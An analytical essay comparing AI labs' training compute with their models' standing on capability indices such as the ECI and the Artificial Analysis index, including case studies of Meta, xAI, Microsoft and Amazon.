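OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for roughly a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the top model has changed 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

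At the current trend, seven weeks of progress equals about two ECI points, less than the margin of error for most of the leading models. The date of the comparison therefore matters too. On 30 November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was in first place, and the correlation with compute used would have been 0.8. OpenAI regained the lead eleven days later. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first among 147 models at its release and 55th of 240 a year later, according to Epoch AI's page *Gemini 3 Pro*.

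Labs hold the lead longer than individual models do, because about half of the changes at the top replaced one OpenAI model with another. OpenAI held first place for 596 of the 635 days between the release of o1-mini in September 2024 and that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Google DeepMind held it for the other 39 days, in two short periods.

This record fits the idea that a lab with a great deal of compute can stay in front, but it is weak evidence that compute decides which lab does. As far as outsiders can tell, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had nearly equal compute throughout the period, with Google DeepMind possibly ahead at the start, yet the two labs spent very different lengths of time at the top.

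### Predicting the next year's order

Epoch AI's central estimates of compute used at the end of 2024 put Google DeepMind first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The rank correlation between this order and the ECI ranking at the end of 2025 is 0.6. Meta ranked third in compute but fifth on the ECI, which accounts for half of the total squared difference between the rankings. The correlation among the other four labs is 0.8.

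An obvious alternative to forecasting from compute is to assume that the ranking won't change. By ECI score, the order at the end of 2024 was OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Meta, and it was the same a year later. The old ranking therefore predicted the new one perfectly, and adding compute could not have improved the forecast. This was partly luck, because less than one point separated Google DeepMind from Anthropic in 2024. If they had been reversed, the rank correlation would have been 0.9 instead of 1, which is still higher than for the forecast from compute.

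The result is similar for the eight months to August 2026, but the gap is smaller. The ECI ranking from the end of 2025 has a correlation of 0.7 with the August ranking, compared with 0.6 for the compute ranking. Neither method would have put Anthropic first.

The labs' ECI ranking at the end of 2024 correlates more strongly with the compute they used a year later (0.9) than their 2024 compute does with their 2025 ECI ranking (0.6). Much of the difference comes from Anthropic, which was already third in capability in 2024 but rose from fourth to third in compute only in 2025. This difference would fit with capable labs finding it easier to obtain chips. But all of it depends on the 2024 compute ranking, and the estimates behind that ranking are so uncertain that the bottom three labs could be in almost any order.

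### A second index and the latest rankings

Around the start of 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 50 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. If SpaceXAI and Meta kept their places from the ECI, the correlation between the labs' ranking and the compute they used would be 0.8. This is slightly lower than with the ECI ranking because Anthropic and Google swap places.

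The two indices differed much more in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, followed by Meta, SpaceXAI, the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai, and then Google. Fortune reported that Google's best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was in tenth place. Among the five American labs, this order has a correlation of only 0.2 with compute used in December 2025. Google was second by compute and last by capability, and this gap accounts for more than half of the total squared difference between the two rankings.

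The tests in an index can also affect the order. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra in that September ranking, but the two tied at 53 points in version 4.3 of the index. For that version, Artificial Analysis upgraded a coding test and added one on automating office workflows. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on the same version, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from July.

Google recovered in the autumn with its Gemini 4 models. A Google slide reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison shows scores on the same index of 61 for Gemini 4 Neon, 60 for Carbon and 54 for the faster Hydrogen. By late November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Neon third. Claude Fable 5.2 also holds the ECI record.

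With Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three, the correlation with the December 2025 compute ranking is back up to 0.6 or 0.7, depending on which of Meta and SpaceXAI is fourth. The same compute figures gave a correlation of 0.2 in September. Nearly all of the change came from Google's new models. By November, the compute figures were almost a year old.

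## How much of the difference between models does training compute explain?

Five labs make a very small sample, but researchers can get a much larger one by comparing individual models' scores with the compute used to train them. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, and attributed 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a public summary from the same research group, repeats that figure. The figure describes how the best score rose over time, and it implies rather little about how rival labs rank, including whether the lab with the most compute will lead.

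### How the study divides up a score

Mertens and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law, chemistry and economics, and corrected them for lucky guesses. They converted each score *y* into log-odds, the natural logarithm of *y*/(1 − *y*). A score of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 90% becomes 2.20. Percentages flatten out as they approach 100, whereas log-odds keep rising roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. The regression is

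$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10}(c) + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}}$$

Here β₀ is a constant and *c* is training compute, calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens of training text. The coefficient β_c is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. The period term δ is the average advantage of later models over those from the first year of the sample at equal compute, so it captures progress that all developers share. The developer term ν is the advantage of one company's models over those of small developers at equal compute and in the same period. This "secret sauce" might be better data, better engineering or a stronger model used as a teacher. The residual ε is specific to the individual model.

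Dividing any of these effects by β_c gives the number of tenfold steps in compute that would have done the same job. The equivalent compute factor is therefore

$$M = 10^{\,\text{effect}/\beta_c}$$

The estimate of β_c was 0.789, and the effect of the last period was 0.692. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.877, and 10 to that power is 7.5. So on average, a developer in 2023 needed 7.5 times as much compute as a developer in late 2024 to reach the same score.

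### What the regression found

Compute's share depends heavily on what is being explained.

| What is being explained | Share attributed to compute |
|---|---|
| Differences among all 809 models | 32% |
| Differences among 122 models from ten major developers | 45% |
| Score of the best model in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) | 77% |
| Score of the best model in the last period (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) | 88% |

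The first two rows come from a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, the model-specific remainder was 47%, larger than compute's share. One reason is that many of the models are adapted versions of others. The 211 base models with known training data account for 770 entries on the main leaderboard, so many entries have the same compute but different scores. Among the major developers, the remainder was 36% and company effects were 14%.

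Companies differed widely in efficiency. Microsoft and Nvidia got about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. The largest advantages were mostly in small models, and part of that advantage probably comes from compute that the formula doesn't count. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it on that model's outputs, and Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic data. Epoch AI points out that the usual way of counting compute leaves out what went into the larger model.

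The estimates are too imprecise to rank the leading labs by efficiency. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI convert to factors of about 10, 9 and 13, but none is statistically distinguishable from a factor of one.

Models from the same company also varied widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. On a second benchmark, of difficult mathematics problems, it was 186 times as efficient, and compute accounted for 73–75% of the best scores.

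### Progress over time and rank among rivals

The models in the table's two frontier rows used hugely different amounts of compute. By the study's estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. It scored 84.6% against 30.2%, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, more than the whole difference. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3.

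Rival labs differ much less in compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. If their training runs differed by similar ratios, the effect on scores would be modest. The table below starts from a model that scores 80%. The middle column uses the slope for all 809 models, and the last column uses the slope of 0.467 that Mertens and colleagues found for the 61 largest models from major developers.

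| Extra training compute | Score with the overall slope | Score with the large-model slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 82% | 81% |
| 3 times | 85% | 83% |
| 10 times | 90% | 86% |

The true slope for large models may be steeper than 0.467, because errors in the compute estimates make any such slope look flatter.

The 41-fold spread between models from one developer equals 1.27 log-odds. If a lab's typical model scored 80%, one of its weaker models would score about 68% and one of its stronger models about 88%. A lab with 1.5 times its rival's compute gains only 2 points from the extra compute, so an ordinary difference in how well the two labs' training projects turn out can easily put the rival ahead.

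The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much compute would explain among the five largest American labs. Differences as large as those in their total compute in December 2025 would produce a standard deviation of about 0.14 log-odds, compared with about 0.5 for the 41-fold spread. Because the share of variance depends on the squares of these numbers, compute would account for less than a tenth of the variation. That estimate is probably too low for the labs' best models, since a lab can drop a disappointing model and release a better one, but it is far below 80–90%.

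*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, reports a similar result in units of time. It uses three families of Llama models to estimate how capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. Its central estimate is that 1.5 times the compute is worth about six weeks of progress at the frontier, and three times the compute about four months. Six weeks is slightly less than the median time a model has spent in first place.

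Mertens and colleagues conclude that no firm is likely to sustain a lead without superior access to compute. Their results support a weaker claim. A lab with a tenth or a hundredth of its rivals' compute will struggle to make up the difference with better methods, but a 1.5-fold gap may not noticeably affect its ranking.

### How much depends on guessed compute

The comparison of Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 also exaggerates how fast compute grew. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from LifeArchitect.ai, which works out at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that gives between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 7 to 32 times less than the LifeArchitect.ai estimate. Even 100,000 H100s running for 165 days at full 8-bit speed would have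 reached only 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With the cluster-based range and the overall slope, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 log-odds to between 1.7 and 2.3, which is still most of the 2.5 rise.

The 5,000-fold increase ends with a model whose compute was almost certainly overestimated. It also has an odd starting point in Llama 2 70B, which was well behind the frontier when it was released. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the study's data for the first period, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 27 times the figure for Llama 2 70B.

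Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the growth of the largest training runs at fivefold a year. At that rate, they would have grown about 13-fold in the nineteen months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Combined with the study's own 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, that growth would account for a little over half of the total improvement. Ho and colleagues arrived at a similar split in a different way. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and they estimated that better methods would have added about 0.3 of that with no increase in compute. Their range for the contribution of better methods was 0.1 to 0.5, so compute's share could be anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths of the total.

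Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates and still found that compute contributed most, but this check is weaker than it appears. The best model in the last period became DeepSeek V3, and the study's compute figure for it, 10^25.8 (about 6 × 10²⁵) FLOP, also looks much too high. DeepSeek V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The standard formula gives the study's figure if all the parameters are counted, and about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only those in use are. With the lower figure, compute accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds difference between the scores of Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek V3, down from 1.5.

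Better figures for closed models are hard to find. Epoch AI fills some of the gaps by estimating compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2 in tests on models whose compute is known. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores, because they are derived from the scores. They also hide models that score unusually well or badly for their compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 by this method was 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the lowest estimate based on its training cluster, as one would expect if the model scored badly for its compute.

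### Large training runs that did not lead

GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale on its release in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week, scored 2.22 with a long reasoning budget, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from the previous September, scored 2.16. GPT-4.5 used perhaps 6 to 27 times as much compute as GPT-4, and Ho and colleagues' slope predicts a gain of 0.30 to 0.55 units from that increase. The actual gain over GPT-4's score of 1.60 was 0.49, roughly what the extra compute should have produced. GPT-4.5 fell behind because other models had gained from a change of method that it lacked.

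That change was reasoning training. Until September 2024, labs typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns from general text, as on post-training, which refines it afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods let labs reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. GPT-5, which came out six months after GPT-4.5 and very likely used less training compute, scored 2.65. Its gain of 0.56 over GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4.

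Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because their data didn't cover the compute these models use while working through a problem. When they added the ten excluded models, the share of frontier progress attributed to compute shrank but was still the largest. Reasoning models have set every record on the ECI since September 2024, so the study provides little direct evidence about the period in which today's leaders reached the top.

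The same pattern appears at SpaceXAI. Grok 3 used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any model on a list Epoch AI compiled in 2025 and twelve times as much as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Neither Grok 3 nor its successor, Grok 4, ever held first place on the ECI. Grok 4 scored 2.51 in July 2025, level with OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier. A month later, GPT-5 did slightly better with about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that most record-setting models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the largest runs grew much faster than that.

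But a lab can need a lot of compute even when its final training run is small. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, the year it released GPT-5. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's size to OpenAI not having enough time or chips for the experiments needed to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Training compute per model therefore leaves out some of the advantage of having more chips.

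### Do better methods help large labs more?

The regression assumes that a better method multiplies training efficiency by the same factor however much compute a lab has. But some methods may work better with more compute. If so, part of the gain that the regression attributes to better methods is another benefit of scale.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared old and new methods by training small models with each. The LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced, needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The remaining error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so the gap widens as compute increases. By contrast, a group of improvements made to the Transformer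 after 2017 helped about equally at every size tested.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these results to a typical large training run of 2023. At that size, the switch to the Transformer made training 352 times as efficient, and the shift to smaller models with more training text multiplied efficiency by a further 3.7. The other changes they counted multiplied it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the first two changes, whose benefits grow with compute. The researchers infer that developers with the most compute have gained most from algorithmic progress.

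The evidence for the general pattern is better than the evidence for these numbers. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the LSTM results have to be extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and about 36,000. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier analysis of published models, found that changes in the exponents were negligible. Mertens and colleagues also checked whether compute had become more valuable over time. Their slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the uncertainty range ran from a fall of about a third to a near-doubling.

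Other results suggest that scale matters. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues had counted this design as a fixed twofold gain, but the two studies found sevenfold and 20-fold gains that kept growing with compute. Forethought considers the evidence for reasoning training suggestive at best. This training reinforces a model's successful attempts at a problem, so it works poorly on models too weak to succeed at least occasionally. Epoch AI thinks better data explains recent progress more easily, because capabilities have kept improving while training compute has grown little.

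Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the effect separates large labs from small ones much more than it separates the leaders from each other, because all the leading labs use Transformers. Tripling the compute cuts the remaining error by about 10% with a Transformer and 7% with an LSTM, so a threefold advantage helps somewhat more with the newer design but isn't decisive. A large lab may also discover such methods first, since their benefits can be hard to see in small experiments.

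*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning ever larger ones. If so, past progress is a poor guide to how many methods exist that work well in smaller runs, which a lab with fewer chips has reason to look for.

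## Why have Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon trailed with so many chips?

Meta trailed in 2025 because its largest training run failed. Its lab probably had about as much compute as Anthropic at the time. xAI came within two months of the frontier that year with fewer chips than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, then fell further behind. Microsoft and Amazon own more chips than Meta but rent most of them out, partly to the labs that now lead the rankings.

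The scores below come from Epoch AI's September 2026 ECI data. The last column compares each model's score with the trend line on its release date, using the slower non-reasoning trend for Llama 3.1-405B and the reasoning trend for the rest.

| Model | Release | ECI | Months behind the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 5 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 10 |
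| Meta's Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 6 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 8 |
| xAI's Grok-2 | December 2024 | 130.8 | 9 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | 5 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 2 |
| xAI's Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 5 |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 8 |
| xAI's Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 7 |

### Meta from Llama 3 to Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, it matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and scored one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best model. It was also the strongest open-weight model available. Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s with about twice the compute of GPT-4, making the training run one of the largest known at the time, according to Epoch AI.

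Llama 4 Maverick, the better of the two models Meta released the following April, scored only four points more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was then almost 12 points ahead. DeepSeek V3 had matched Maverick's score more than three months earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B.

Most of the gap came from Maverick's lack of reasoning training. The trend for non-reasoning models, extended to April 2025, reaches about 136. Maverick was three points below that, just as Llama 3.1-405B had been nine months before. The other nine points are the distance between the non-reasoning and reasoning trends. Meta's conventional training had therefore roughly kept pace, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek had moved on to reasoning training, which Meta had not yet used in a released model. A shortage of chips doesn't explain this well, since DeepSeek had released its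 reasoning model, R1, eleven weeks before Llama 4.

### What went wrong with Llama 4

Meta was also training a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. Maverick and the smaller Scout were trained partly on Behemoth's outputs (distillation), so Behemoth's weaknesses limited them too. In *Meta Superintelligence*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) blamed Behemoth's failure on two design choices, as well as poor data and weak coordination.

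One of Meta's design choices concerned attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. To reduce it, Meta divided the text into blocks and, in many of the network's layers, limited each token to earlier tokens in the same block, so the first token of a block has no access to anything before it. This seriously handicaps a reasoning model, because its chain of thought can run to many thousands of tokens and cross several blocks. Patel and colleagues think Meta lacked the tests on long texts that would have revealed the problem early.

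The other choice was how to route tokens in Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model. In such models, a router normally picks which parts of the network, called experts, will process each token. Meta started with the reverse, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from a large batch. This keeps the experts equally busy during training, but a finished model writes one token at a time, which leaves each expert with very few tokens to choose from. Meta switched to the normal method partway through the run, and Patel and colleagues believe the model ended up clearly worse than if Meta had used that method from the start.

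Meta also changed its data during the run, moving from public collections of web pages to text from its own web crawler, which it struggled to clean and rid of duplicates. Patel and colleagues trace much of this to management. Researchers were pursuing competing ideas, nobody in charge chose between them, and some design changes went into the model without the usual tests in small comparison runs.

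Patel and colleagues are writing from outside Meta and present this account as their belief. It fits what is known about Meta's chips. Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, although its cluster for frontier models held 100,000. Meta may have needed some of the others for experiments, but if a lack of chips had been the main thing holding Behemoth back, it would probably have used more of them.

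### Would more chips have closed the gap?

At the end of 2024, Meta's recommender systems used more than half of its running chips. Giving the lab all the running chips would have multiplied its compute by about 2.3. By Ho and colleagues' estimate of how compute affects capability, that would have added about three ECI points, a quarter of the gap between Maverick and the trend. If the lab had only a quarter of the running chips, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the gain would have been about five points. Recommenders could therefore account for some of the gap, but probably less than half.

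Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e at the same date, slightly less than the central estimate for Meta's lab. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 141.8, almost nine points more than Maverick.

Late delivery doesn't explain much of the weakness of Meta's Llama 4 either. xAI had its first 100,000 chips running in September 2024, only a few months before Meta finished its cluster, yet Grok 3 scored six points higher than Llama 4 Maverick.

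The delay between buying chips and releasing a model matters much more for the rankings at the end of 2025. Meta's lab roughly quadrupled its compute during that year, but its best public model dated from April, before most of the new chips arrived. That helps explain why Meta trailed xAI so badly despite having more compute. By August 2026, after Meta released models trained since then, the gap had narrowed to one point.

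Meta had also lost Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the first Llama paper and left in 2023 to co-found Mistral. But Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B after they left, so their departures can't have been decisive. The lack of leadership that Patel and colleagues describe fits the timing better, and Meta's response suggests it saw people as a large part of the problem.

### The rebuilding

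In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Patel and colleagues report that the typical offer to a top researcher was $200 million over four years, and that some leaders at OpenAI turned down a billion dollars or more. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, SemiAnalysis' follow-up a year later (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), reports that Meta had hired at least 14 researchers, mostly from OpenAI, by the end of June 2025.

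The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta kept the model's parameters private, ending its practice of releasing its best models openly. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Muse Spark led on some health and image benchmarks but was weak at coding and at agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Measured by ECI score, the model reduced Meta's lag from about 22 months to six.

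Extra compute probably explains only part of that jump. Muse Spark scored almost 20 points more than Maverick, but a fourfold increase in training compute, in line with the growth of the lab's total, would add only about five points by Ho and colleagues' estimate. The *Muse Spark* page on LabIndex, a site that tracks AI models, states that the new recipe could reach Maverick's level with a tenth of the compute. That improvement in efficiency would help more than a fourfold increase in compute. Meta changed its staff, software and training methods at about the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

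Meta then lost some ground on the ECI. Four months after the original Muse Spark, version 1.2 scored 2.6 points higher, while the trend rose by 4.6. Meta made faster progress on the Artificial Analysis index, where the original scored 43 and version 1.2 scored 54, seven points below the leader, Claude Opus 5 (OODA Loop, *Muse Spark 1.2*). In early September, a version of Muse Spark 1.3 that only Meta's partners could use reached 62, behind only two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) found that one test, on which version 1.2 had scored 35%, contributed more to the improvement than any other.

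### The case that Meta's compute will yet tell

In July 2026, before these later releases, Kan and colleagues argued that Meta was the company most likely to catch Anthropic and OpenAI. They gave more weight to how fast Meta was improving than to Muse Spark's rank, and they expected compute, data and talent to keep it improving.

Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Advertising pays for Meta's chips, no cloud customers compete for them, and the company was building five campuses of at least a gigawatt each. They expected recommenders and advertising tools to use much of this compute, but the sites they assigned only to Meta's AI lab would still give it training compute comparable to either rival's through 2027.

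But those chips don't work as one machine. Prometheus, the first of the five campuses to start running, consists of 27 data centres at six sites, one of them at least 75 kilometres from the others. A signal crosses a cluster in 1 to 10 microseconds but takes at least 500 to travel 100 kilometres through fibre. Pre-training requires chips to exchange results constantly, so Meta keeps it within one region. Reinforcement learning, which is used to train models to reason, is easier to spread out because the model's attempts at problems can run separately.

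Meta also has an unusual source of data for reinforcement learning. It began recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, which show how people do real office work. It also assigned about 3,000 engineers to turn such work into training tasks. For comparison, Mercor, one of the largest sellers of these tasks, logged expert hours equivalent to about 4,800 full-time workers in the second quarter of 2026.

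Kan and colleagues thought that Meta could well overtake Google within six months, but even in their optimistic case, they did not expect it to match Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of the year. They said they would change their minds if, for example, Meta signed a long-term deal to sell compute that it could not take back, or if its top researchers left.

Meta's strongest evidence since then is a pair of models it trained at Prometheus and released on 12 October, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta said it had caught up with the frontier (Bell, *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, 2026). Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) credits larger base models, the models that pre-training produces before any refinement. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with the older Muse Spark 1.3 on two groups of tasks, one similar to those it had targeted in post-training and one it had not targeted. Given its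 score on the first group, Muse Wonder Full did better on the second than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict. This is some evidence that scale gave Meta's models broader ability, although Meta chose both the tasks and the comparison.

Independent results for Meta's new models were good at first. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points above GPT-6 Astra and two below Claude Opus 5.5. LeMagIT's *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026) also places the new models level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and below Opus 5.5.

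Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, but Google's best model, the highest-scoring from any other company, reached only 50. Muse Wonder Full went from two points behind the leader to at least eight. The new version bases 60% of the score on tests with private questions or answers, so Meta may have tuned its models too closely to public tests. The version also added harder coding and science tests, which could explain the drop on their own. Muse Wonder Full still came first on one of the nine tests, which measures how well models work with PDF documents.

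By early December, Meta was again well behind. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives the standard Muse Wonder a score of 44 at $6.95 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27. Meta had overtaken Google in September, but Google's Gemini 4 Neon now scored 61. Kan and colleagues were therefore right about Google for a few weeks, but wrong by the end of their forecast period.

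Meta may also have less of a compute advantage than its campuses suggest. In July 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the growth of its training compute to rival OpenAI's. But by Epoch AI's central estimates, the compute of Meta's lab fell from 65% of OpenAI's at the end of 2024 to 57% a year later, and from slightly more than Anthropic's to slightly less. The ranges around these estimates are wide enough that Meta may actually have gained ground. There are no comparable estimates for the end of 2026, so we can't yet tell whether Meta has the projected lead in compute. If it does, the effect on its models would mostly appear in 2027.

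### xAI's rise and slippage

xAI, founded in 2023, reached the frontier group faster than Meta returned to it. It trained Grok-2 on 20,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle. It then built Colossus 1, where the first 100,000 chips had become about 200,000 by February 2025. Grok 3 and Grok 4 followed within a year, and at its release in July 2025 Grok 4 was less than one point behind OpenAI's o3-pro, the highest-scoring model available.

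xAI did this with a little over half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024. It could concentrate more of that compute on a single model, because it had fewer users to serve. Epoch AI thinks it spent less on inference than on R&D in 2024. Heavy spending on one run got xAI close to the frontier but did not make up for OpenAI's better compute efficiency, since GPT-5 soon beat Grok 4 with a much smaller run.

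xAI then took seven months to release a better model. The company had fallen about nine months behind the trend by the time it released Grok 4.20 in February 2026, and the new model only narrowed the gap to five months. Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April, scored three points lower than Grok 4.20. Grok 4.5 was eight months behind the trend at its release, and Grok 4.6 was seven months behind.

Slower growth in compute explains part of this decline. During 2025, xAI's compute went from just over half of OpenAI's to about 35%. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, that 1.5-fold relative drop is equivalent to about six weeks of progress. The lag grew by about five months between Grok 4 and Grok 4.6, so the remaining three or four months must come from other causes, such as rivals' better methods or xAI's choice of what to train and when.

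Even after SpaceX began renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, SpaceXAI had around 1.1 million H100e, almost twice what it had used at the end of 2025. Its models were falling behind even as its own compute grew, because its rivals were improving faster.

### Why Microsoft and Amazon supply other labs

Microsoft's best-known models, the Phi family, are deliberately small. Phi-4, released in December 2024, has only 14 billion parameters, yet it scored 131.0 on the ECI, two points more than Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion. Getting that much capability out of a small model takes considerable skill, but Phi-4 was still about ten points below the trend. Amazon's Nova Pro, released the same month, scored 123.9, slightly less than the original GPT-4 from March 2023, though GPT-4's central score falls just within Nova Pro's range of 111.1 to 126.6.

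Both companies have released more models since then. In August 2025, Microsoft introduced MAI-1-preview, a general-purpose model from its Microsoft AI division, and said it had used about 15,000 H100s for training. That is less than half of one percent of the compute Microsoft owned at the end of the year, and slightly fewer chips than Meta had used for Llama 3.1-405B. Amazon released its second generation of Nova models that December. Epoch AI's September 2026 list has no scores for the MAI or newer Nova models, so their exact rank on the ECI is unknown. Neither company is near the top of version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Meta shared first place on its nine tests.

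The companies have had good commercial reasons to leave frontier models to others. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and gained the right to use its models. It paid OpenAI only 20% of its revenue from selling them, according to Epoch AI, and an agreement in April 2026 ended those payments. Microsoft could therefore sell frontier models without paying for the research behind them. Its contract with OpenAI also restricted its development of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most work, until the two companies revised the terms in October 2025.

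Amazon took a similar position with Anthropic, investing $8 billion in it by the end of 2024. In 2025, cloud companies received about $360 million from Anthropic as their share of sales made through their platforms, while Anthropic's cloud bill was $6.8 billion. Renting out computing power therefore brought them far more revenue than reselling Claude. Anthropic is also a large customer for Amazon's own chips. If half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 went to Trainium2, Anthropic was using about 58% of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed.

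A cloud company can't rent out the chips it is using to train its own models. Microsoft was so short of capacity in 2025 that it rented chips itself, and it was almost certainly the customer behind 72% of CoreWeave's revenue that year. Renting out chips brings in predictable income, whereas a training run can fail, as Meta's Behemoth did. Meta had no comparable cloud business, so it had less reason to leave frontier models to other companies.

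Good access to other labs' models does not guarantee good products. Kan and colleagues argue that Microsoft wasted its early lead in AI coding tools and made poor use of OpenAI's technology. In October 2026, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub launched Copilot Fusion, a coding tool that runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

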